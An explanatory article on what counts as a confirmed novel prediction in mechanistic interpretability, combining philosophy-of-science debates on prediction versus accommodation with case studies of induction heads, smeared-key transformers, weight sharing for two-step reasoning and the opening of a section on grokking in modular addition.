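# Confirmed novel predictions from mechanistic interpretability research

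## What counts as a confirmed novel prediction

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and computations that cause it. Such an explanation can be persuasive but wrong. One good way to check it is to predict something that nobody has looked at yet but that should be true of the network if the explanation is right, and then test the prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes prediction part of the field's goal. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to do something else useful with it.

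When the check succeeds, the researchers have a confirmed novel prediction. Philosophers have disagreed for almost two centuries about what makes a prediction novel and whether novelty should matter, and interpretability researchers use the word "prediction" for several different things.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network passes numbers that encode an image or a passage of text through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple further step. A layer's output for a particular input is a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

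To train a network, developers start with random weights, feed in examples and measure how wrong the outputs are with a single number, the loss. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training loss is the error on the examples used for this, while test loss is the error on examples held back to check whether the network has learned anything that carries over to new cases.

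Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for every possible next token. Each layer usually contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Training determines which earlier tokens each head draws on and what it copies.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French or an image containing a curve. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers now look for directions in the activations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) criticizes the use of "feature" for both the property of the input and the pattern inside the network that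 represents it.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One much-studied circuit in the small language model GPT-2 is a group of attention heads that finishes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the right name, "Mary".

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it or blanking out its activations, and then running the network again to see what it can no longer do. A less disruptive experiment swaps activations instead of deleting them. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one component's activations, and pastes them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The swap doesn't show where the network represents what the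 two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Few sciences have such good access to what they study as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight exactly, can intervene anywhere and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but still do not understand the system. This access also makes it tempting to pick out only the evidence that fits, because anyone can take millions of measurements of a network in an afternoon, and some will support almost any explanation.

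### Why a prediction can outweigh a fit

In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758. An amateur astronomer in Saxony saw it that Christmas, after both Newton and Halley had died. Lakatos (1973) claims in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* that Halley calculated the return to the minute, but the forecast was accurate only to within a few months. That was still surprising, because hardly anyone without Newton's theory had a reason to expect the comet's return. Many theories could have accommodated its earlier visits, that is, fitted an explanation to results already known.

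William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a successful prediction like the comet's return is better evidence than the earlier visits, because a theory that leads to a surprising truth cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar" but that scientific thinkers should not rely on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this debate, which remains unsettled, to the present.

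Karl Popper is the most famous advocate of testing theories by their predictions. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. Popper came to think that no case could count against the theory. It could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one, since both could be said to feel inferior and need to prove that they dare to commit the crime or attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear shifted slightly outwards, by an amount that astronomers could measure during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. For Popper, a confirmation counts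 only when it comes from a risky prediction like this, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail.

Imre Lakatos built on Popper's work but argued that scientists do not drop a good theory over one contrary observation. When a planet strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers checked their instruments, or supposed that another planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up and a protective belt of assumptions they can adjust. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new facts, as the search for the unseen planet did. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate facts that others have already found.

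Much of interpretability research assumes that networks represent features as directions. Researchers won't abandon that assumption because of one anomalous experiment, and by Lakatos's standard they don't have to. A better test is whether successive revisions to the assumption lead them to facts they would otherwise have missed.

### Unknown at the time, or merely unused

Popper and Lakatos used a temporal definition of novelty, under which a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Carrier (1988) recounts in *On Novel Facts* that Lakatos at first also required the fact to be "hitherto unexpected", then weakened this requirement by also admitting old facts that a programme explained in a new way.

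Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and that it does so slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the right rate, and on the usual telling Einstein did not use that figure to construct the theory. He seems to deserve credit for this even though the measurement was old, which is a problem for judging novelty by date alone. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that novelty should depend on how the theorist arrived at the theory, and his proposal led to the idea of use-novelty. A fact is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

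John Worrall made the idea more exact. A general theory often has free parameters, which are quantities it does not fix. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine that light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands and calculate the wavelength. The theory with that wavelength then fits the bands, but this is no evidence that light is a wave, because the physicist assumed it was to calculate the wavelength. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that does support the wave theory, because nobody adjusted the theory to fit that pattern.

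Worrall holds that use-novelty depends on whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory, which is a matter of logic. Critics object that use-novelty makes evidence depend on what a theorist was thinking, but he replies that those thoughts are only a clue to whether the fact was needed. He also denies that timing matters by itself, and defends this view against rival accounts in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*.

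Under a strict standard, a result counts as a novel prediction only if it follows from the explanation, was not used to build it, and was not already known. The last condition is useful in interpretability because outsiders can rarely tell which measurements shaped an explanation, and a researcher who already knew a result may have fitted the explanation to it without noticing. Checking when a result became known is much easier. This standard would exclude the precession of Mercury's orbit, which was known before general relativity explained it, and some good evidence about networks. Excluding such evidence is worthwhile when there is little record of how researchers reached their explanation.

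### The case against, and the risk of overfitting

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before the data come in usually has an independent reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis. Colin Howson put the argument in terms of probability. In his version, two frameworks start out equally probable. One implies the observation outright, while the other implies it only after a scientist has tuned a free parameter to match. The tuned version is more specific than the framework it came from, so it cannot be more probable than that framework was. It therefore starts with a lower probability than the framework that needed no tuning and, other things being equal, ends with a lower one, regardless of whether the hypothesis or the observation came first.

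Data used to build a hypothesis can clearly still support it. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates a class's average test score, where the scores used in the calculation are also the best possible evidence for the result. Mayo judges evidence by whether the test was severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why prediction impresses people. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the results of 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about one in 6 × 10^29, so even someone who thought it very unlikely that the second person had a reliable method should now prefer that explanation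 to luck. Marc Lange then considered a case in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. There, the person who watched is just as believable about toss 100, because anyone can see the pattern. On Lange's reading, successful prediction matters when observers cannot otherwise tell whether the parts of a hypothesis belong together.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position of this kind. Real data contain noise. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise as well as the pattern, which is overfitting, and it will then do badly on new data. They build on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model M will predict by the score

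log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is the version of M that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Good fit raises the score and every extra parameter lowers it. Their two imaginary scientists are Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and forecasts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data from the start. If both theories are on the table and anyone can compute the scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If outsiders cannot see the theories or do not know how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has nothing comparable to offer.

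Readers of interpretability papers usually cannot see how much an explanation was adjusted to fit the results. Researchers choose which components to include in a circuit, which prompts to test, how to ablate and how to score the result, and each choice acts as an adjustable parameter that nobody counts. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers alternating between guesses and experiments until they are satisfied, then publishing only the final description. Hitchcock and Sober's argument applies most strongly in this situation, and it is a better reason to care about novel predictions in this field than any general rule about science.

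Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has committed to a prediction has a motive to adjust the data to fit it, while one who builds a theory around existing data has less reason to do so. This is much less of a worry when a model's weights are public, because anyone can rerun the experiment. A confirmed prediction also doesn't prove a theory true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the cautionary cases Johannes Kepler's *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), some of whose key claims led to striking successes but were entirely false.

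### Three things that papers call prediction

An unexpected discovery inside a network cannot confirm an explanation, because nobody derived it from one beforehand. Many celebrated interpretability results are discoveries of this kind. For example, a small transformer learned to add numbers on a clock face, and researchers had to take the network apart to find out that it used trigonometry.

More often, researchers decide that a component does a certain job, ablate it and report that the job suffers "as predicted". This is a real test, since the ablation might have had no effect, but it is a weak one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same damage can fit several accounts of what the component does, and compares the problem to one in research on zebra finches. Silencing one region of the bird's brain stops its song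 at once because the sudden change also disturbs downstream circuits, but the song returns after permanent damage to that region. Ablating an attention head also affects later components, which partly make up for the loss by an amount that varies with the input. A drop in performance therefore shows that the component was involved, but seldom shows what it was doing.

The strongest kind of prediction starts from a finished explanation. Researchers derive a consequence that they didn't use to build the explanation, often about a different situation, such as a network with an altered design, a training run with less data, or an input that should cause the model to make a mistake. If they then test the prediction and find what they derived, and nobody had seen it before, it is a confirmed novel prediction in the strict sense. Such cases are much rarer than discoveries or ablation checks.

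Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They point to "interpretability illusions", which are convincing interpretations of a network that later proved false, and to published explanations of the same behaviour that contradict each other.

### What philosophers ask of interpretability's explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refers to things that really exist, traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and is falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Correct predictions of outputs can establish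 behavioural faithfulness without establishing explanatory faithfulness.

The theory of "circuit efficiency" explains sudden improvements late in training by how efficiently a network can run rival circuits. They class it as failing their requirement that a theory refer to real things, because efficiency is a hypothesised quantity rather than an identifiable part of the network. Yet the theory led to some of the field's clearest advance predictions, which a later section covers. A theory can evidently predict successfully without mechanistic detail.

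Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge a proposed decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. They also argue that behaviour is evidence about mechanism, especially unexpected behaviour in edge cases, where different algorithms fail in different ways. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat even the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. They also want researchers to state exactly what operation a component performs, and then derive what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

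Many famous puzzles about neural networks occur mainly in small artificial settings. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) worry that an explanation tailored to one of these puzzles may be true but not help anyone understand other networks. They would prefer researchers to use the puzzles to test broad theories.

### Five questions to put to every case

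These arguments leave no single test that a prediction passes or fails. They do suggest what to ask.

1. Did the researchers state the prediction before they had the result? A dated preprint or public post can settle this. The words "we predicted" in a finished paper cannot, because authors write papers after the experiments. Pre-registration, the public recording of a prediction and its test in advance, is the firmest evidence and is still uncommon in the field.

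2. Does the prediction follow from the mechanism, and not equally from rival accounts? Jarrett Leplin, a philosopher of science, required that no competing theory give a viable reason to expect the same result. If ordinary experience of training networks leads to the same expectation, success does little for the mechanism.

3. Who ran the test? Peter Lipton argued that scientists are poor judges of whether they have fudged their own theories and that their colleagues often see it better. A team testing its own idea also decides when to stop looking.

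4. Did the test use a new model or new data? A forecast about more prompts of the same type, on the same network, is close to a repeat measurement. Predictions about a different kind of fact, or about a network that played no part in building the explanation, put more at stake. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same across models of different sizes while the particular heads that carry it out change, so a claim about the algorithm may survive the move where a claim about one head would not.

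5. Could it have failed? Popper noted that soothsayers protect themselves by being vague. A forecast that ablating a head will "affect" some task is very hard to get wrong. A forecast that a network's accuracy will collapse once its training set shrinks below a stated size is easy to get wrong, and the people who make it have something to lose.

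## Induction heads and the test by changing the architecture

Language models predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts. For example, once a story has introduced a Mrs Potter, "Potter" becomes a good guess after the next "Mrs". Researchers call this improvement in-context learning because it comes from earlier text in the same input, without any change to the model's weights.

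In 2021, researchers at Anthropic analyzed some very small transformers and found a circuit that uses repetition of this kind. They named its main component the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. To test the idea, they altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and predicted how in-context learning would change.

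### How two attention heads complete a pattern

A text might contain "Mrs Potter" and, a few sentences later, "Mrs" again. At each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers.

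1. At "Potter", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about "Mrs" into Potter's position. That position now holds a record of both tokens.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query from "Mrs".
3. The induction head's key at "Potter" comes from the copied record of "Mrs". It matches the query, so the head attends to "Potter".
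4. The head copies "Potter" to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

The circuit completes any repeated pair of tokens, even two random ones that never appeared together in training, so it doesn't rely on a stored fact such as "Potter" often following "Mrs". Researchers can therefore find it by feeding a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. They look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make that token more likely. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that does both, because tracing the wiring is too hard in large models.

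An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit. As Olsson and colleagues explain, a head in such a model computes each attention score from only the current token and the token it might attend to. An induction head has to attend to "Potter" because of the token before it, and a one-layer model has no earlier head to copy that information into Potter's position.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed saved snapshots of 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they compared a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its average loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and it stayed near that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. A gap of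 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The team also examined models' predictions token by token on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the phase change, models became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that recurs, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this mistake by predicting "Dursley", which had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

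This evidence is observational, and the team acknowledges that something else could have caused both changes. Perhaps a model learns at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads and several other useful mechanisms together. The timing is also weaker evidence for the larger models, because the team had only about 15 snapshots of each. All the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except for some small ones trained only on books.

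### Smeared keys

A standard transformer needs two layers for induction only because the key at "Potter" carries no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply that information directly. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

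Here α is a number learned separately for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head works normally. When it is close to 0, the key at "Potter" is almost entirely the key of "Mrs", so a later "Mrs" can match it directly. The change affects only keys, so the head still copies the value at "Potter", and one layer is now enough.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change that ordinary one-layer models never have. Deeper models might go through it earlier, since they no longer have to build the first half of the circuit. The team also predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

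The one-layer smeared-key model did acquire in-context learning, and the two-layer model acquired it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. Olsson and colleagues say the same holds for larger models, but they present only one- and two-layer smeared-key models.

The one-layer result is the more informative of the two, because a single-layer model should not have had a phase change if the change came from learning to combine layers in general. Smearing doesn't isolate induction perfectly, though, because giving a head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens could also help with other patterns. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, but add that larger models may also use other mechanisms, or may change mechanism later in training.

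### Ablations and how the team graded them

Olsson and colleagues also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the team was less sure what to infer, because some of the learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together. They did not ablate heads in their large models, because the computation needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model.

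Unusually, the paper grades its own evidence. The grades below are for the best argument available in each case.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

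The smeared-key experiment gets a grade of medium for small models and weak for large ones, lower than the ablations. That seems right if the question is what a finished model uses, since an ablation tests that model directly, while the smeared-key experiment tests a model with a different architecture.

For large models, the team relied partly on examples. In their 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also did more abstract work. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language that should come next. Another sorted phrases such as "purple snake" and "April lion" into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the correct category. These examples make it plausible that induction could support more than literal copying, but don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning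 works this way.

### How the circuit forms

The claim that the circuit causes the phase change has held up well in small networks that other people built. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer network on a classification task. The network received eight labeled items and had to label a ninth, which belonged to the same class as one of the eight. Accuracy rose slowly at first, while the network learned to guess among the eight labels it was shown instead of all 32. Accuracy then jumped, just as one head began attending to the previous token and the other to the correct label.

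Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a simplified induction head with only two adjustable parameters, and the jump still occurred. Reddy's explanation is that the change is sudden because the steps of the circuit depend on each other. Better matching in the second head helps little until the first head has copied the right information, and neither helps until the final classifier can use the result. The loss therefore barely falls at first and then drops steeply.

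The account also predicts a condition under which the circuit should fail to form. The slow guessing stage gets the final classifier started. If every existing label appears in every context, guessing among the visible labels is no better than guessing at random, so the slow stage should disappear and the network should have difficulty learning the circuit. Reddy first saw this in the simplified model, where only two of six training runs succeeded, and explained the failures with a mathematical description of the loss. Reddy then tested the full network. It learned the task reliably when there were more labels than the context contained, but not when the two numbers were equal, which confirmed this small prediction. The next section covers formulas for when induction heads form, along with the work on progress measures.

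In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from two examples. From the start of training, they fixed some of the circuit's activations at the values a working circuit would have, and watched how the rest developed. Using this "clamping", they identified three parts that have to develop together: copying the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. With the other parts already in place, matching and label copying each improved fairly smoothly. The importance of label copying was a surprise, since earlier researchers had mostly assumed it was easy and concentrated on matching. It also helped to explain delays, because adding more labels slowed the copying, while adding more classes of character slowed the matching.

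Singh and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with ablations. Removing the strongest induction head from the second layer of their trained network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head from that layer had almost no effect. But without the strongest head, the others together still reached about 98% accuracy, the same as the strongest head alone, so the single-head ablations could wrongly suggest that the others were irrelevant.

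A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), tests Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis in an even simpler setting. It reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities and tracks them through training. Three grew much larger than the rest, and together they make up an induction head. The loss fell as they emerged.

All of these tasks reward matching and copying, and a network can hardly solve them any other way. Results on these tasks show that forming an induction circuit can produce a sudden improvement, but not that ordinary language models get most of their in-context learning from such circuits.

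### Two meanings of in-context learning

"In-context learning" usually means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Japan:", it should answer "Tokyo". Olsson and colleagues instead measured the fall in loss between early and late tokens, because this didn't depend on picking particular tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

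At first, ablations of larger models seemed to support the wider claim under the few-shot definition too. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing induction heads significantly reduced few-shot accuracy. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the task was to predict repeated patterns in artificial token sequences. Removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

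Meanwhile, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that another kind of head carries a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". To find one, a researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, inserts that average into a prompt whose examples have scrambled answers, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. Heads that pass this test are now called function vector heads. Some also behave like induction heads, but others don't copy repeated random sequences at all.

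Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they had no heads in common. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

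An ablation could therefore mislead by removing heads that act partly as induction heads and partly as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt first reproduced the earlier finding that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they removed function vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference widened as models grew.

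Singh and colleagues' warning applies here too, because other heads can take over the work of the ones a researcher removes, making the removed heads look less important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads at once, which left fewer heads to compensate, but the remaining heads could still have been doing some induction. This remaining induction is a poor explanation for the whole difference, though, because function vector heads with low induction scores still mattered.

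The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the gap between loss early and late in the context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. The last result does not fit well with the idea that induction heads matter most in small models, but Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from models without MLP layers, which Yin and Steinhardt did not study.

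The two measures require different abilities. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so copying what followed them last time helps more and more as a text goes on. In Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tasks, the correct answer does not appear in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it. To answer "Tokyo" after a list of other capitals, the model has to recognise the relation and apply it to Japan.

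*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the pattern on both measures in three more models. Removing function vector heads increases the loss early in a text, and the increase then stays roughly level, whereas the increase from removing induction heads keeps growing through the text. This probably explains much of the disagreement, because Olsson and colleagues' measure subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so an equal increase at both cancels out, however large it is.

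Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning because some appear to develop into function vector heads. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads only at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads emerged. Many function vector heads had started out with high induction scores, and none went the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more capable mechanism. They propose suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, which would be a good test. They also consider an alternative, that these heads do several jobs at once and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

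Whether Olsson and colleagues are right that induction heads produce most in-context learning therefore depends on how in-context learning is defined. Their claim is well supported for the fall in loss in small models at the time of the phase change, but it looks wrong for few-shot tasks in larger trained models.

### Sharing weights to fix two-step reasoning

A second team used a circuit to predict how an architectural change would affect a quite different ability. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether a transformer could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964".

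They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts. The training data included every individual fact, but they left 5% of the facts out of the two-step examples. They then ran an easier test on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step examples, and a harder one on combinations of those held-out facts.

In one run, the model fitted its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never scored above 9.2% on the easier test. It approached a perfect score on that test only after about 50 times as much training. This long delay between fitting the training examples and succeeding on new ones is called grokking. The model failed completely on the harder test, even after 2 million training steps.

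To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs and identified which entity each intermediate state most resembled. They found a two-part circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact, retrieving "Michelle" by layer 5, and the upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Because the layers have separate weights, the model needs one copy of a fact in the lower layers to use it as a first step and another in the upper layers to use it as a second. Training never uses the reserved facts as a second step, so it creates no pressure to store them in the upper layers. The team confirmed that the lower layers still retrieved the right intermediate entity for reserved facts, which suggests that the failure occurs in the upper layers.

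If this is right, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help, because both steps could then use a fact stored once. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four and retrained the model. It began to succeed on the reserved facts, though much later than on the easier test.

The team also studied a task that requires comparing two entities, such as deciding which of two people is older. An ordinary transformer passed the harder test on this task. Its circuit looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. This fits the explanation well, but it is accommodation rather than prediction because the team found the reason after seeing the success.

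In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the circuit with a different weight-sharing transformer and a dataset of the same design. Their model also learned to combine reserved facts. It fitted the training data by about 100,000 steps and began consistently finding the right intermediate entity after another 200,000. It learned to use that entity reliably only after a million steps. So another team has also seen the benefit of weight sharing, although He and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer for comparison.

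Their other results complicate the explanation. When they added two-step examples that used the reserved facts in both positions, the model learned to answer through the same intermediate step within 300,000 training steps. They conclude that the model already reasons this way about facts with plenty of two-step examples, and that long training gradually extends this reasoning to the other facts rather than creating a new kind. When they added examples that used the reserved facts only as second steps, accuracy still rose late in training, as in grokking, but the model no longer reached the correct answers through the intermediate entity. So a late rise in accuracy isn't enough to show that the two-step circuit has formed.

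He and colleagues then taught their trained models 2,000 new facts. A model with the two-step circuit could often use a new fact as the first step immediately. When the new fact was the second step, the model found the right intermediate entity but failed to reach the answer. Weight sharing should have prevented this failure if the only obstacle were that each half of the network stores its own facts. The model evidently also has to learn to retrieve a fact from the kind of internal state that the first step produces. Wang and colleagues' prediction came true, but their explanation for it seems incomplete.

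### The five questions applied

Olsson, Reddy and Wang, with their colleagues, each published the prediction and the result together, and none of the papers includes a dated record of the prediction. But Olsson and colleagues describe what a partial contribution from induction heads would look like, which makes it harder to count every outcome as a success.

The smeared-key prediction follows more closely from its mechanism than the weight-sharing one does. The formula supplies exactly the information that a one-layer model lacks, and few people would think of it without knowing the circuit. Weight sharing was already an established idea, which Wang and colleagues adapted from the Universal Transformer, a 2019 design that applies the same layer repeatedly. Someone who knew nothing about the two halves of the circuit might have tried it anyway. Reddy's prediction is specific, because someone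 without an account of the slow stage would have little reason to expect that showing the network every label would make the task harder to learn.

In all three cases, the people who proposed the explanation also ran the first test. Later work by He and colleagues provides outside support for weight sharing. The later induction-head studies described here examined the circuit in other models, but none repeated the smeared-key experiment.

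Each test required training new networks, but the data were less independent. Wang and colleagues kept the same artificial world, Reddy kept the same task, and Olsson and colleagues trained the smeared-key models on the same text as their other small models.

All three predictions could have failed visibly. The one-layer model could have trained without a phase change, as every ordinary one-layer model had, and accuracy on the reserved facts could have stayed at zero. The forecast for deeper smeared-key models was safer, since Olsson and colleagues said only that the phase change "might" come earlier.

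## Progress measures and whether they anticipate grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly starts to succeed on new examples after a long delay, and its accuracy beforehand doesn't indicate that this will happen. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, and Wang and colleagues later saw it in two-step reasoning.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was computing, then looked for signs of that computation earlier in training. They tracked it with progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while visible performance changes suddenly. Their measures cannot predict when a network is about to grok. Such a prediction would be an impressive test of the explanation behind the measures, and a later study of induction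 heads comes closer to making one.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

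When they took the finished network apart, they found that it adds numbers by rotation.

1. The network converts each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a turn.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This gives the point for a + b. Since 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 130 and 17 land on the same point.
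3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

The network does this at five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. The table shows this sum for three possible answers to 50 + 80. For simplicity, it weights the five frequencies equally, although the network does not.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
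|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

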